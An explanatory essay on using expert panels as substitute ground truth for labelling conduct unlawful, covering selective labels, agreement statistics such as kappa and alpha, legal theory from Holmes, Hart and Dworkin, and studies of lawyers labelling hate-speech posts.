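# Expert panels as a substitute for ground truth on whether conduct is unlawful

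## Why experts are asked to label conduct that no court has judged

An adjudication panel is a group of experts who each judge the same case so that their judgments can serve as its label. Researchers and companies use these panels to check judgments of illegality when there is no court decision to compare them with. For example, if a bank's AI system rates a transaction as 90% likely to be fraud, the bank would ordinarily test that rating by collecting many transactions with the same rating, waiting, and counting whether about nine in ten turn out to be fraud. This test requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each transaction, and for most suspected wrongdoing nobody ever supplies it. The tester then scores the system against the panel's answer, which is called the reference label.

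### The missing verdicts

American financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Courts could try only a small fraction of that number. Much wrongdoing also goes unnoticed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated that only about a third of frauds at large American public companies come to light. The estimate relies on the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed companies, and its collapse brought them new auditors and closer scrutiny from short sellers and journalists. Earlier accounting studies support the assumption that these companies had been no more fraudulent than others beforehand. On that assumption, the share of frauds that normal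 scrutiny catches is the rate at which existing frauds surfaced at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients. The ratio was between 0.29 and 0.52 depending on the measure of misconduct, with a best estimate of 0.33. If anything, that is too high, because even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds.

Even when misconduct is detected, a court may never rule on it. In legal practice, misconduct counts as fraud only if it involves misrepresentation, materiality and intent. Dyck and colleagues concede that they cannot show intent, which only a court can establish. The cases in their data all settled before a court could do so, because the insurance that covers directors and officers does not pay for executives whom a court convicts. Their count of corporate fraud, though careful, is therefore a count of allegations. Policing cases can also go unjudged. Harcourt reports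 in *Unconstitutional Police Searches and Collective Responsibility* that researchers studied 115 searches, and that courts never saw the vast majority of the unconstitutional ones.

Existing verdicts may be quite unrepresentative of the conduct as a whole because parties do not settle or appeal at random, as Steging and Zbiegień (2025) point out in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*. Their data from the European Court of Human Rights suggest how much cases that go further might differ from the rest. Among fair-trial cases from before 2015, the Court's ordinary seven-judge Chambers found a violation in 87% of 5,031 cases, while the 17-judge Grand Chamber, which takes only a few cases, found one in 63% of 157. The gap may come partly from how the Grand Chamber judges and partly from which cases reach it, and the percentages alone cannot separate the two.

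Fraud teams' own decisions also limit the evidence they have. Labels arrive late, through investigations, disputes, chargebacks (reversed card payments) or the police, and when a bank blocks a payment, nobody learns whether it was honest. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The standard example is bail, where nobody observes whether a person the judge kept in jail would have reoffended if released. Accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can therefore mislead, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that they may overstate accuracy where it matters most.

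Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that if nothing restricts how the unseen labels may turn out, two worlds can match on all the available evidence while the automated decisions are all correct in one and all wrong in the other. Deng proposes having analysts audit a random sample of cases, together with an assumption about how fast fraud changes. This deals with the selection, but it treats the auditor's answer as the truth, which is in question when the auditor is a human expert and no court will ever rule.

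A tempting shortcut is to treat past enforcement as the truth. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data tasks in simulated businesses, the model GPT-6 Astra had to find couriers who steal orders. It counted a courier as a thief if the company's risk engine had deactivated that courier or staff had confirmed a theft, and its statistical models then scored 0.932 against those labels, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The benchmark's authors describe the history as "reliable in one direction only". A high score against it means that the models reproduce the company's past decisions well, including the mistaken ones. (The prompt had recommended these labels, and the model's own note called them proxies, so this is hardly a story of a careless model.)

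In some cases, the true label cannot be known, and each way of filling it in rests on an untestable assumption. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) call this label indeterminacy in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*. In their medical example, doctors withdrew life support from 1,650 of 2,676 patients in hospital after cardiac arrest, and nobody can find out whether those 1,650 would have recovered. The researchers tried ten ways of handling the missing labels, some of which used the opinions of a panel of 38 specialists. The resulting models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes. Yet for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%.

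An AI system's score on decided cases alone may not show whether it can be trusted on the rest. Steging and Zbiegień observe that a settled lawsuit poses the same problem as the withdrawn treatment: excluding it skews the sample, but including it requires a label that can't be known. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates cases with certain and uncertain outcomes separately, using ordinary metrics for the first group and imperfect expert guesses for the second.

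### Who sits on a panel

Expert panels are often treated as a gold standard, as Schoeffer and colleagues note, but "expert" covers people with quite different jobs. Lawyers apply a rule to a set of facts. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests whether language models can assess compliance with the European Union's AI Act. Its six legal experts were a mix of law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, and three of them reviewed each document.

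Compliance officers work to a lower threshold than courts do. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for American bank examiners, describes staff who identify, research and report suspicious activity. They decide whether to file a report, and may have to file one on a suspicion that later proves groundless. Investigators reconstruct events, such as who sent the money and who knew about it. Prosecutors ask whether the evidence would persuade a court and whether the case deserves the resources, so they can decline a case even if they think the suspect is guilty. Professional peers, such as doctors reviewing another doctor's treatment, judge whether the work met the standard of the profession.

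If a panel mixes experts such as compliance officers and prosecutors without specifying the question they should answer, a compliance officer's "yes" may mean "worth reporting" and a prosecutor's "no" may mean "not provable". The tester would then record a disagreement about the law where there was none.

### What happened, and whether it was unlawful

A panel may have to decide what happened, whether it was unlawful, or both. Deciding whether it was unlawful requires legal characterization, which means assigning settled facts to a legal category. For a payment from a stolen card, nearly all the doubt is about the facts, because hardly anyone disputes the law once it is clear who made the payment. But people can agree on the words of a filmed speech and still disagree about whether they amount to incitement.

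A single probability doesn't show how much of an AI system's uncertainty is about the facts and how much is about the law. An estimate of 90% may mean that the alleged facts are 90% likely to be true and would certainly be fraud, or that the facts are certain and are 90% likely to be fraud. It may also combine the two, such as 95% for the facts times 95% for the law given those facts. A panel that receives an agreed statement of facts can test only the legal part of the estimate.

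Legal research usually takes that second route, often by using facts that a court has already found. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave the model GPT-5.4 the facts of free-expression cases as the European Court of Human Rights had written them up after hearing both sides. Even so, the two questions were not fully separated. In a case about printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner, the Court accepted that the restriction had a basis in Turkish law because neither party disputed it. The model, which had not seen the parties' submissions, leaned towards finding the restriction unlawful. Raina and colleagues suggest that the missing information may explain the difference. A panel of lawyers working from a summary runs the same risk. More documents might resolve their disagreement in such a case, but if they disagree about a filmed speech,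 there may be no further evidence to give them.

### How to measure agreement

Because a panel's labels can't be checked against known answers, researchers usually first measure how often its members agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same label, but it is close to useless when violations are rare. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the example of a search for a kind of phrase that makes up 1% of a text. Two annotators could each mark 1% of the text, choose completely different passages, and still agree on 98% of it.

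Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Suppose two lawyers each review the same 100 cases and each call 6 of them unlawful. They agree on 92 cases, calling 2 unlawful and 90 lawful. By chance, they would both choose "unlawful" with probability 0.06 × 0.06 and both choose "lawful" with probability 0.94 × 0.94, which adds up to 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. If each lawyer instead calls 50 cases unlawful and they still agree on 92, chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.84.

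| | Violations rare | Violations common |
|---|---|---|
| Both lawyers choose "unlawful" | 2 | 46 |
| Both choose "lawful" | 90 | 46 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement | 0.887 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on "unlawful" | 0.33 | 0.92 |

The last row gives the share of the lawyers' "unlawful" labels on which they agreed, here 4 out of 12. The matching figure for "lawful" in the first column is 0.96. Some statisticians recommend reporting this pair of figures alongside kappa, as Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) explain in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. These two lawyers agree very well about what is lawful but rather badly about what is unlawful, and the user of the panel probably most wanted to know what is unlawful.

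The low kappa in the first column is a reason to distrust a single lawyer's "unlawful" labels, even though the same two lawyers could produce both columns. Suppose every case has a correct answer and each lawyer, independently, gets about 4.2% of cases wrong in either direction. The expected counts match the first column if 2 cases in 100 are truly unlawful, and the second if 50 are. In the first setting, about two thirds of the cases that each lawyer calls unlawful are in fact lawful, because mistakes on the 98 lawful cases outnumber the 2 violations. When both lawyers call a case unlawful, they are right about nine times in ten, which is a good argument for using a panel.

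Real studies show the same pattern. Raina and colleagues had three law students check whether GPT-5.4's answers contained each required step of legal reasoning. The students agreed 97% of the time, but their multi-rater kappa was only 0.14 because nearly every answer contained nearly every step. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two legally trained annotators judged whether passages in French court decisions applied a legal article without citing it. They agreed on only 66.6% of passages, with a kappa of 0.33. The students had higher agreement but lower kappa, and neither statistic alone would give a sensible ranking of the two groups.

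Panels often have more than two members, some of whom skip cases or answer on a scale. Krippendorff's alpha can be used in all these situations. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. On a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Alpha is also 0.29 for the two lawyers in the first column, so it has the same problem when violations are rare. Artstein reports that computational linguists tend to accept values above 0.8 as reliable and sometimes settle for less. *AIReg-Bench* reports an alpha of 0.651 for its legal experts and describes this as too low for strong conclusions.

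A high agreement score can also mislead. Artstein constructs an example in which two annotators barely beat chance within each of two groups of sentences (0.06 and 0.19) but score 0.70 when the groups are pooled, because they can tell the groups apart. A legal panel tested on a mix of blatant frauds and plainly innocent payments could reach a high kappa in the same way while still guessing on the borderline cases it was convened to judge.

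Two lawyers can also agree and both be wrong. If each case has one correct answer, the lawyers in the example made at least 8 errors between them, one for each disagreement. The table doesn't show how many more they made, since both could be wrong about any of the other 92 cases. Lawyers who learned the same outdated rule, for example, will agree even where it gives the wrong answer. Artstein therefore treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient for correct labels, and counts it as evidence even of consistency only when the raters follow written guidelines and work independently on representative material.

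Raina and colleagues asked three AI models to grade, on a scale from 1 to 5, the same legal reasoning that students had graded. The models agreed with one another much more than the students did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but their grades correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The researchers conclude that the models are no substitute for human graders. That may be right, but the students scarcely agreed beyond chance, so their average is an unreliable standard, and the correlations do not show which group graded better.

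## What it means for an expert's label of "unlawful" to be correct

An expert who labels conduct "unlawful" could mean that a court would find it unlawful, or that "unlawful" is the correct legal answer regardless of what a court would decide. A researcher who collects such labels may only want to know what share of qualified experts would give them. All three approaches support the same label for a blatant fraud, but they can diverge in borderline cases, where panels also split.

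Suppose a statute, less detailed than real insider-trading laws, makes it a crime to trade on "information that is not public". A trader belongs to a paid chat group with 400 members, where someone posts a rumour that a company is about to receive a takeover bid. The trader believes it and buys shares the next morning, and the company announces the bid that afternoon. Nobody disputes these facts. The only question is whether a rumour that 400 subscribers could read was public. Ten securities lawyers study the file, and seven label the trade unlawful while three label it lawful. An AI system rates it 70% likely to be unlawful.

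### Law as a forecast

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law as predictions of what courts will do. People pay lawyers, he argued, to predict when judges will use the force of the state against them. Holmes imagined a "bad man" who cares nothing for morality but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. This man wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts are likely to do, not whether the law follows from ethical principles. On this view, a duty to keep a contract is just a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it.

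On this view the ten lawyers are forecasters, and their split is evidence about how a court would rule. But a panel would need a more precise version of Holmes's definition. The bad man wants to know his overall risk, which includes the chance that nobody catches him. If prosecutors bring only one such case in 20 and courts convict in 70% of those, his risk is 3.5%, but the panel should not label the trade lawful for that reason. The panel has to assume that a court hears the case. It also has to know which court, because a higher court may overturn a lower one.

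The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the main reply in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). He compares courts to the official scorer of a game. Without a scorer, the players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. Once they appoint a scorer, the scorer's rulings are final, but a player who calls out the score is still applying the rule, not predicting what the scorer will say. The scorer is also applying the rule and can get it wrong. Statements about the score would all be predictions only in a different game, "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer chooses.

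Hart pointed out that a court's ruling can be final without being correct, which matters for anyone who scores experts against verdicts. If a court acquits the trader, the seven lawyers forecast the verdict wrongly, but they may still have applied the statute correctly while the court misapplied it. Holmes's view rules this out, because it treats a claim about the law as a prediction of what courts will do.

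Hart writes that when a rule is unclear, a "guarded prediction" of what the courts will do is often the most useful answer a lawyer can give. He adds that such predictions usually work because judges treat rules as standards they must follow. Similarly, we can predict that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally, but only because the player accepts the rule.

### How far the rules settle a case

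Holmes's second argument bears on whether there is a correct answer for the lawyers to find. "You can give any conclusion a logical form," he wrote. A judge can always read an unstated condition into a contract, and does so because of some belief about policy or the practice of the community. People therefore misunderstand judicial dissent when they assume that one side has made a logical error.

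The American legal realists of the 1930s pushed this further. Karl Llewellyn wrote that rules matter only as far as they help to predict what judges will do, and are otherwise "pretty playthings". Scholars in the later critical legal studies movement, as Steging and Zbiegień summarise it, saw law as a political practice whose outcomes reflect existing power. The argument rests on the premises that legal rules and principles often support more than one result, and that when they do, something besides the rules must explain the result, such as the judge's values or the interests of powerful groups.

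If that is right, the seven lawyers and the three may differ in outlook rather than skill. A panel of lawyers with different backgrounds might split three to seven instead, without anyone on either panel having made a mistake. Even unanimous agreement might show only that the panel's members share an outlook.

Hart accepts part of the first premise but denies that it holds across the whole of the law. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) uses the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. General rules have to use general words, and people could not communicate with such words unless they had standard instances that nobody doubts. A car, for example, is plainly a vehicle. Hart distinguishes this core from a penumbra of debatable cases, such as roller skates or a toy car, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Someone has to decide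 whether these count as vehicles, because logic shows only what follows from that decision.

More careful drafting would not remove the problem. In his later chapter, Hart traces it to two human limits: lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully settled what they want. The lawmakers who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet had never considered whether quiet mattered more than the pleasure of children with electric toy cars. Rules of interpretation help, but they also consist of general words that need interpreting.

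The trader's case seems to fall in the penumbra. The statute clearly covers a director who trades on unpublished results and clearly does not cover a reader who trades on a front-page story. The chat group resembles a newspaper because anyone can pay to join, but it also resembles a private tip because hardly anyone has. On Hart's view, neither the seven lawyers nor the three need be mistaken. A later conviction would settle the law from then on, at least where courts follow precedent, but it would not show that the three had been wrong.

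Some labels are still better than others. Hart thought a choice in the penumbra should rest on resemblances that a lawyer can defend as relevant and close enough. Shaw recounts in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* that Hart, in a 1956 essay, placed this discretion between choosing arbitrarily and applying a definite rule. A lawyer who called the trade lawful because the trader seemed likeable would have made a mistake even in the penumbra.

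Hart's reply works well against the extreme sceptics. A rule is still a rule even if nobody can list all its exceptions, just as a promise still binds although a friend's sudden illness may excuse you from keeping it. He thought that legal theorists who study mainly hard cases come to believe that all cases are hard. Llewellyn himself later called his remark about playthings "unhappy words". But the reply is less helpful to anyone running a panel, because testers convene panels largely for doubtful cases, where Hart agrees with the sceptics that the rules alone do not determine the answer.

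Other critics doubted whether the core is as secure as Hart thought. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, recounts the reply of the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who imagined a working truck set up in the park as a war memorial. Everyone would call it a vehicle, but Fuller thought we could not tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. The trading statute raises the same difficulty. Suppose a regulator tells an employee with unpublished results to buy one share, as a test of whether the company's monitoring system detects the trade. Every word of the statute fits, so a panel that looked only at the words would unanimously label the purchase unlawful, a label Fuller would question.

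Hart and Fuller would interpret a unanimous panel differently. Hart describes plain cases as those in which people generally agree that a word in a rule applies, so on his account wide agreement among competent lawyers is part of what makes a case plain. On Fuller's account, the lawyers could all agree that the word applies and still misunderstand the rule.

### One right answer

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that judges are free to choose the outcome in hard cases. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. Both the community and the legislators are deeply divided over whether signing a contract on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Dworkin argues that the question of whether the contract is valid may well still have a right answer.

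Dworkin starts from the way lawyers talk. They assume that an act either is a crime or is not, and they use "not a crime" as the opposite of "a crime". The court has a duty to convict if the act is a crime and the accused has no other defence, and a duty to acquit if it is not a crime. Lawyers have no word for a third category in between, though an opponent might claim that one exists. Dworkin agrees that a legal system could have one, and suggests the name "criminous" for acts that a judge would be free to punish or not.

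A subtler opponent accepts that there are only two categories but says that sometimes neither statement is true, just as "she is middle-aged" may be neither true nor false of someone on the border of middle age. Dworkin examines three arguments for this view.

The most popular argument is that legal words are vague. Dworkin replies that a statute's effect depends not only on the meaning of its words but also on the principles lawyers use to decide what to do with vague ones. One possible principle is that a vague statute changes the law only in the cases its words indisputably cover. Dworkin doesn't recommend this principle, but it would give a definite result even when a word is vague, and the trader would go free. Hart points out that such principles are vague too, but Dworkin treats this as one more fact for the lawyer to take into account in working out the answer.

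Another argument that some legal questions have no answer comes from legal positivism, the view that law exists only because of human acts such as commands or enactments. If nobody ever decided whether chat-group rumours are public, neither answer seems to be the law. Dworkin replies that if "the trade is a crime" is true exactly when lawmakers have done what it takes to make it true, then it is false whenever they have not. So if lawmakers have done nothing, the trade is not a crime, and the question has an answer.

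A positivist can avoid this problem by holding that p is false only when lawmakers have actively ruled it out. Dworkin compares this to a game in which scholars discuss Dickens's character David Copperfield as if he were real. Under strict rules, they may assert or deny only what Dickens wrote or implied, so many questions about David have no answer. Under looser rules, they may also assert whatever best explains what Dickens wrote, so nearly every interesting question has an answer. Dworkin says it is a question of fact which game a country's legal practice resembles. He thinks American and British practice resembles the looser one.

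The argument that Dworkin considers most influential also bears most directly on panels. It holds that if reasonable lawyers still disagree once they know all the facts, neither side can prove its case, so neither can be right. Dworkin replies that a claim can be true even if nobody can prove it. The Dickens scholars cannot force one another to agree, but they can give reasons and recognise good ones on the other side. A philosopher who called those reasons an illusion would soon form his own opinions about David if he joined the game.

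For Dworkin, a legal answer is right if it follows from the best justification of the settled law. Lawyers first compare how well rival justifications fit the existing statutes and decisions. If two fit equally well, the better one comes closer to the rights people actually have. In the trader's case, one justification might be that all investors should have equal access to information, which favours the seven lawyers. Another might be that insiders should not abuse confidences, which probably favours the three, since the trader owed nobody any secrecy. Dworkin thinks that ties between such theories would be "so rare as to be exotic" in a developed legal system. Some members of the panel are therefore almost certainly mistaken, although the vote doesn't prove which.

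Critics usually reply by challenging the comparison of political theories. A moral sceptic would say that no political theory is better than another, so nothing can break a tie between theories that fit the law equally well. A non-sceptic might still think that values such as equal access and loyalty can't be measured on a common scale. Dworkin thinks neither objection has been established, but admits he hasn't shown that they never could be. He also doesn't expect a search of the law reports to settle whether ties occur, because judges argue in every judgment that one side has the better case, and lawyers would dispute any supposed tie.

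A panel could offer its members a third option, "the law leaves this open". Dworkin predicts that lawyers will rarely agree that two theories fit equally well, so few members should choose it. If many did, that would count against his thesis without refuting it, since a lawyer might choose the option only because they were unsure. Even if he is right, and the trader's case has a correct label, the tester still has no way to look it up.

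### Three readings of 70%

The AI system's estimate of 70% matches the panel's seven-to-three vote numerically, but whether the two agree depends on what the 70% is an estimate of.

If a figure of 70% is a forecast, it means courts would convict in about seven out of ten cases like this one. Ten lawyers who accepted that figure would all expect a conviction, so if asked for a single label, all ten would vote "unlawful". A seven-to-three vote could come from lawyers who all put the chance near 50%, seven slightly above and three slightly below. The share of "unlawful" votes is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of conviction, and a tester who wants forecasts should ask each lawyer for a probability.

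If it is about the correct legal answer, as Dworkin understands it, the 70% measures confidence. The trade is either unlawful or not, much as Richard III either murdered the princes in the Tower or did not. Suppose each lawyer independently has a 70% chance of being right, and that before the vote both answers seemed equally likely. The three "lawful" votes cancel three of the seven, and the remaining four each multiply the odds by 0.7/0.3:

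(0.7 / 0.3)⁴ ≈ 30

Odds of 30 to 1 are a probability of about 97%, so the panel would be far more confident than the AI system. But this figure depends on the experts judging independently. If the seven had all copied their view from one textbook, which also had a 70% chance of being right, their seven votes would count as only one against the other three, and the probability would fall to about 16%.

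Hart's view makes this second reading harder to use. If the case is in the penumbra, there is not yet a correct answer for the system to be 70% sure of. The system would need to give separate probabilities for "clearly unlawful", "clearly lawful" and "open", because a single probability of "unlawful" can't express all three. It might put them at 20%, 5% and 75%.

If the 70% is about expert opinion, it means seven in ten of all qualified lawyers would call the trade unlawful. No individual label is then correct or incorrect, because each is a data point about that opinion. The panel's vote is consistent with the estimate but does little to confirm it, because seven votes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 90% for the share among all qualified lawyers.

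This reading is attractive because testers can use it without settling the dispute between Hart and Dworkin. The closest view in legal theory is probably Dennis Patterson's. As Steging and Zbiegień describe it, legal truth lies in the accepted forms of legal argument, not in some external fact. But Patterson asks whether an argument is of an accepted kind, and counting experts' votes doesn't measure that. The tester also has to tell the experts whether to predict the verdict or apply the statute. Otherwise, the share who answer "unlawful" will mix answers to two different questions.

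### Open law and unknown verdicts

Legal indeterminacy, the subject of the dispute between Dworkin and the sceptics, means that the legal materials do not yield a single answer. Steging and Zbiegień warn against confusing it with label indeterminacy, which is a problem with the data, not the law. For example, a lawsuit that ends in a settlement has no verdict.

Schoeffer and colleagues set label indeterminacy out formally. Each case i has a true label Yᵢ. Sometimes a researcher who doesn't know Yᵢ can find it by collecting more evidence. In other cases no evidence could reveal it, and there are several plausible substitutes, Yᵢ¹, Yᵢ² and so on, with no principled way of choosing among them. Either kind of indeterminacy can occur without the other:

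| | A court rules | No court rules |
|---|---|---|
| The law is clear | A court convicts a director who traded on unpublished results: neither kind | The director settles before trial: label indeterminacy |
| The law is open | A court convicts the chat-group trader: legal indeterminacy | The trader settles before trial: both kinds |

Almost any lawyer could guess the verdict that the director's settlement prevented, so its absence does little harm in practice. The trader's settlement is a much more serious problem because guessing the verdict there depends on an undecided point of law.

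The table treats a court's verdict as the true label. If the true label is instead the correct legal answer, a verdict is not enough to determine it, because courts make mistakes. Dworkin could then accept that no one can verify the label in the trader's case and still deny that the law is indeterminate. If the label is the share of qualified lawyers who would call the trade unlawful, it is fully knowable in principle, and the tester can learn more about it by asking more lawyers.

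A tester who has the panel's votes but no verdict must turn a seven-to-three split into a label. Steging and Zbiegień list several ways to do this, and found that the choice could greatly change a model's predictions. The tester could average the votes to get 0.7, which assumes that an average of legal opinions means something. The tester could instead label the trade unlawful if at least one lawyer votes "unlawful", or lawful if at least one votes "lawful". Either rule assumes that the lawyers on one side are right whenever the panel splits. Keeping only unanimous cases assumes that lawyers who all agree are correct, and would remove the trader's case from the data.

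## Studies in which lawyers label posts and documents

The seven-to-three split over the chat-group trader was an invented example, but a few studies have measured how often legally trained people disagree when they judge the same material. Most use social media posts, where the text is itself the alleged offence. A labeller can therefore read all of the conduct in a few seconds, and the remaining doubt is mostly about how the law classifies it.

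### Prosecutors and invented posts

Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, asked prosecutors from one of Germany's two cybercrime prosecution centres to decide which of 156 posts were punishable as incitement to hatred under section 130 of the German Criminal Code. German prosecutors must open an investigation when they see a punishable post, so using real posts could have led to criminal cases. Volunteers instead wrote short texts, never published, that they thought would count as incitement, using real hate speech as a model.

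The prosecutors had no checklist and relied on their training and experience. Zufall and colleagues describe the prosecutors' kappa as high and treat it as an upper limit for other labellers. Laypeople who judged the posts by their own reading of the text of section 130 agreed very little.

The prosecutors' agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a panel, but they shared a profession, an employer and probably many habits in deciding which posts to pursue. Their agreement shows how consistently one centre applies section 130, and a panel that also included judges and defence lawyers might agree less. The prosecutors also saw the posts without the surrounding conversation, so none of them could reach a different answer by looking up the author or the thread.

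### Breaking an offence into elements

Another group of laypeople in the same study worked through a decision tree that splits the offence into its elements, the separate conditions that must all hold before the conduct is punishable. The final version of the tree follows a 2008 European Union decision that requires every member state to punish incitement to hatred or violence. Section 130 puts that decision into German law.

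One branch of the tree concerns the target. The post must attack a group, or a person as a member of that group, and race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin must define the group. The other branch concerns conduct: the post must incite hatred or violence. As a formula:

punishable = (protected group OR person attacked as its member) AND (incites hatred OR incites violence)

A post that calls the French "frog eaters" names a national group but expresses at most contempt, so it does not meet the conduct condition. A post that urges people to burn Muslims in their mosques meets both conditions. A post that urges people to hunt down refugees does not meet the target condition under the EU rule, because refugees may have any race, religion or origin. German law would cover it, since section 130 also protects "sections of the population".

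Zufall and colleagues took the definitions of the tree's terms from German case law, which requires, for instance, that incitement to hatred go beyond rejection or contempt and aim to create or deepen hostility. Laypeople given the tree and these definitions agreed more with one another and with the prosecutors than laypeople given only the statute. The prosecutors never used the tree, so the study doesn't show whether it would make lawyers more consistent too.

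*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) describes a scheme that takes the same approach to the German defamation offences, using six yes-or-no steps. They cover whether the target has a legal right to honour, whether the post disparages the target, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether freedom of expression outweighs the right to honour. The organisers of a research competition supplied 3,263 tweets labelled under this scheme, about 13% of them as criminally relevant.

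Several of those steps are fairly mechanical, but weighing free expression against honour is not. In a borderline case, a labeller who reaches that step faces much the same judgement as a lawyer without a scheme. The scheme helps by showing where the difficult judgement is, if somebody records the answer at each step. The competition's data gave only the final label for each tweet, so one of the researchers went back over 797 tweets and recorded every step.

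Final labels can also hide disagreement about the law. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) analyses a post that calls ethnic Germans "potatoes" and says they deserve to be wiped out. von Cossel considers Germans a protected group and reads the post as a call for violence against them, but concludes that it isn't punishable under the first paragraph of section 130, because that paragraph also requires a threat to the public peace and a majority faces no realistic threat of exclusion. *Operationalizing the legal concept of 'Incitement to Hatred' as an NLP task* (Zufall, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) places Germans outside the section's protection altogether because they are the majority. Two lawyers who each followed one of these analyses would both label the post "not punishable", and their kappa would not reflect their disagreement about whom the section protects.

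### Why agreement falls from the elements to the offence

Zufall and colleagues paid two laypeople to apply the tree to their full dataset of 1,000 posts, using a manual of explanations and examples. A fully qualified lawyer applied it to 101 of the posts. Kappa ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 for the target group and the conduct, but only from 0.33 to 0.43 for the label "punishable". These figures compare the laypeople with each other and with the lawyer, so none of them measures agreement between lawyers.

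The labellers in the study by Zufall and colleagues did not separately judge whether a post was punishable. That label followed automatically from their answers about the elements, and kappa can drop at this step without any new disagreement. This is a simpler explanation than the one Zufall and colleagues give, which is that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation.

Suppose two labellers review the same 1,000 posts, and each finds a protected group in 200 and inciting conduct in 200. Suppose also that the two elements occur independently and that kappa is 0.60 for each.

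| | Posts where each labeller says yes | Posts where both say yes | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 200 | 136 | 0.60 |
| Inciting conduct | 200 | 136 | 0.60 |
| Punishable (both elements) | 40 | about 18 | 0.44 |

When one labeller finds an element, the other finds it too 68% of the time. To agree that a post is "punishable", both must find both elements, and 68% of 68% is 46%. A third element of the same kind would lower kappa to 0.31. Elements in real posts are probably related, so the true figures would differ somewhat, but the fall that Zufall and colleagues observed is about what one would expect from this calculation. A tester should therefore expect more disagreement about an offence with many doubtful elements than about any one of them, even from a panel that handles each element equally well.

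The lawyer's figures are also based on very few punishable posts. Von Cossel, who reused the dataset, counts 102 posts labelled by the lawyer, 9 of them as punishable. If a layperson also called 9 posts punishable and 4 of them matched the lawyer's, kappa would be 0.39. With 5 matches, it would be 0.51. A single post can therefore change kappa by 0.12, which is more than the width of the published range for "punishable".

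### The same tweets under three laws

*Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgments of three annotators with legal or related training. They read 100 hateful English tweets about immigrants and women and decided whether each was prosecutable under Greek, Italian and British law, working from English translations of the laws. One was a doctoral candidate in criminal law, one was a master's student in criminology, and one had a master's degree in European law.

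Each annotator spent about ten hours on the work. They spent three hours studying and summarising the laws, and also had to look up further legislation before they felt able to judge responsibly. They spent the other seven hours on the tweets, researching slang, abbreviations and hashtags for some of them.

| Annotators who called the tweet prosecutable | Greek law | Italian law | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
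| All three | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Two | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| One | 32 | 17 | 22 |
| None | 48 | 58 | 59 |
| Average kappa between pairs | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Agreement on "prosecutable" | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The last row, calculated from the vote counts, gives the proportion of one annotator's "prosecutable" labels that another annotator also gave. Under Greek law it was just over a third. The panel split on 48 of the 100 tweets, and the number of prosecutable tweets would be 4 if the label required three votes, 20 if it required two, and 52 if it required one.

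The annotators cast the same number of "prosecutable" votes under Greek and Italian law, 76 out of 300, but under Italian law those votes fell more often on the same tweets. Kappa was therefore lower for Greek law, and the rarity of violations, which often lowers kappa, can't explain the difference. Since the annotators and the tweets were the same for both, the difference must come from the laws or from how well the annotators understood them.

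Lawyers may agree more when a law clearly excludes some cases, because a clear exclusion is easy to apply consistently. Korre and colleagues point out that the Italian law doesn't cover gender, which put most of the tweets outside its scope. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because agreement was just as high in Britain, where they say tweets outside the Italian law might be punishable.

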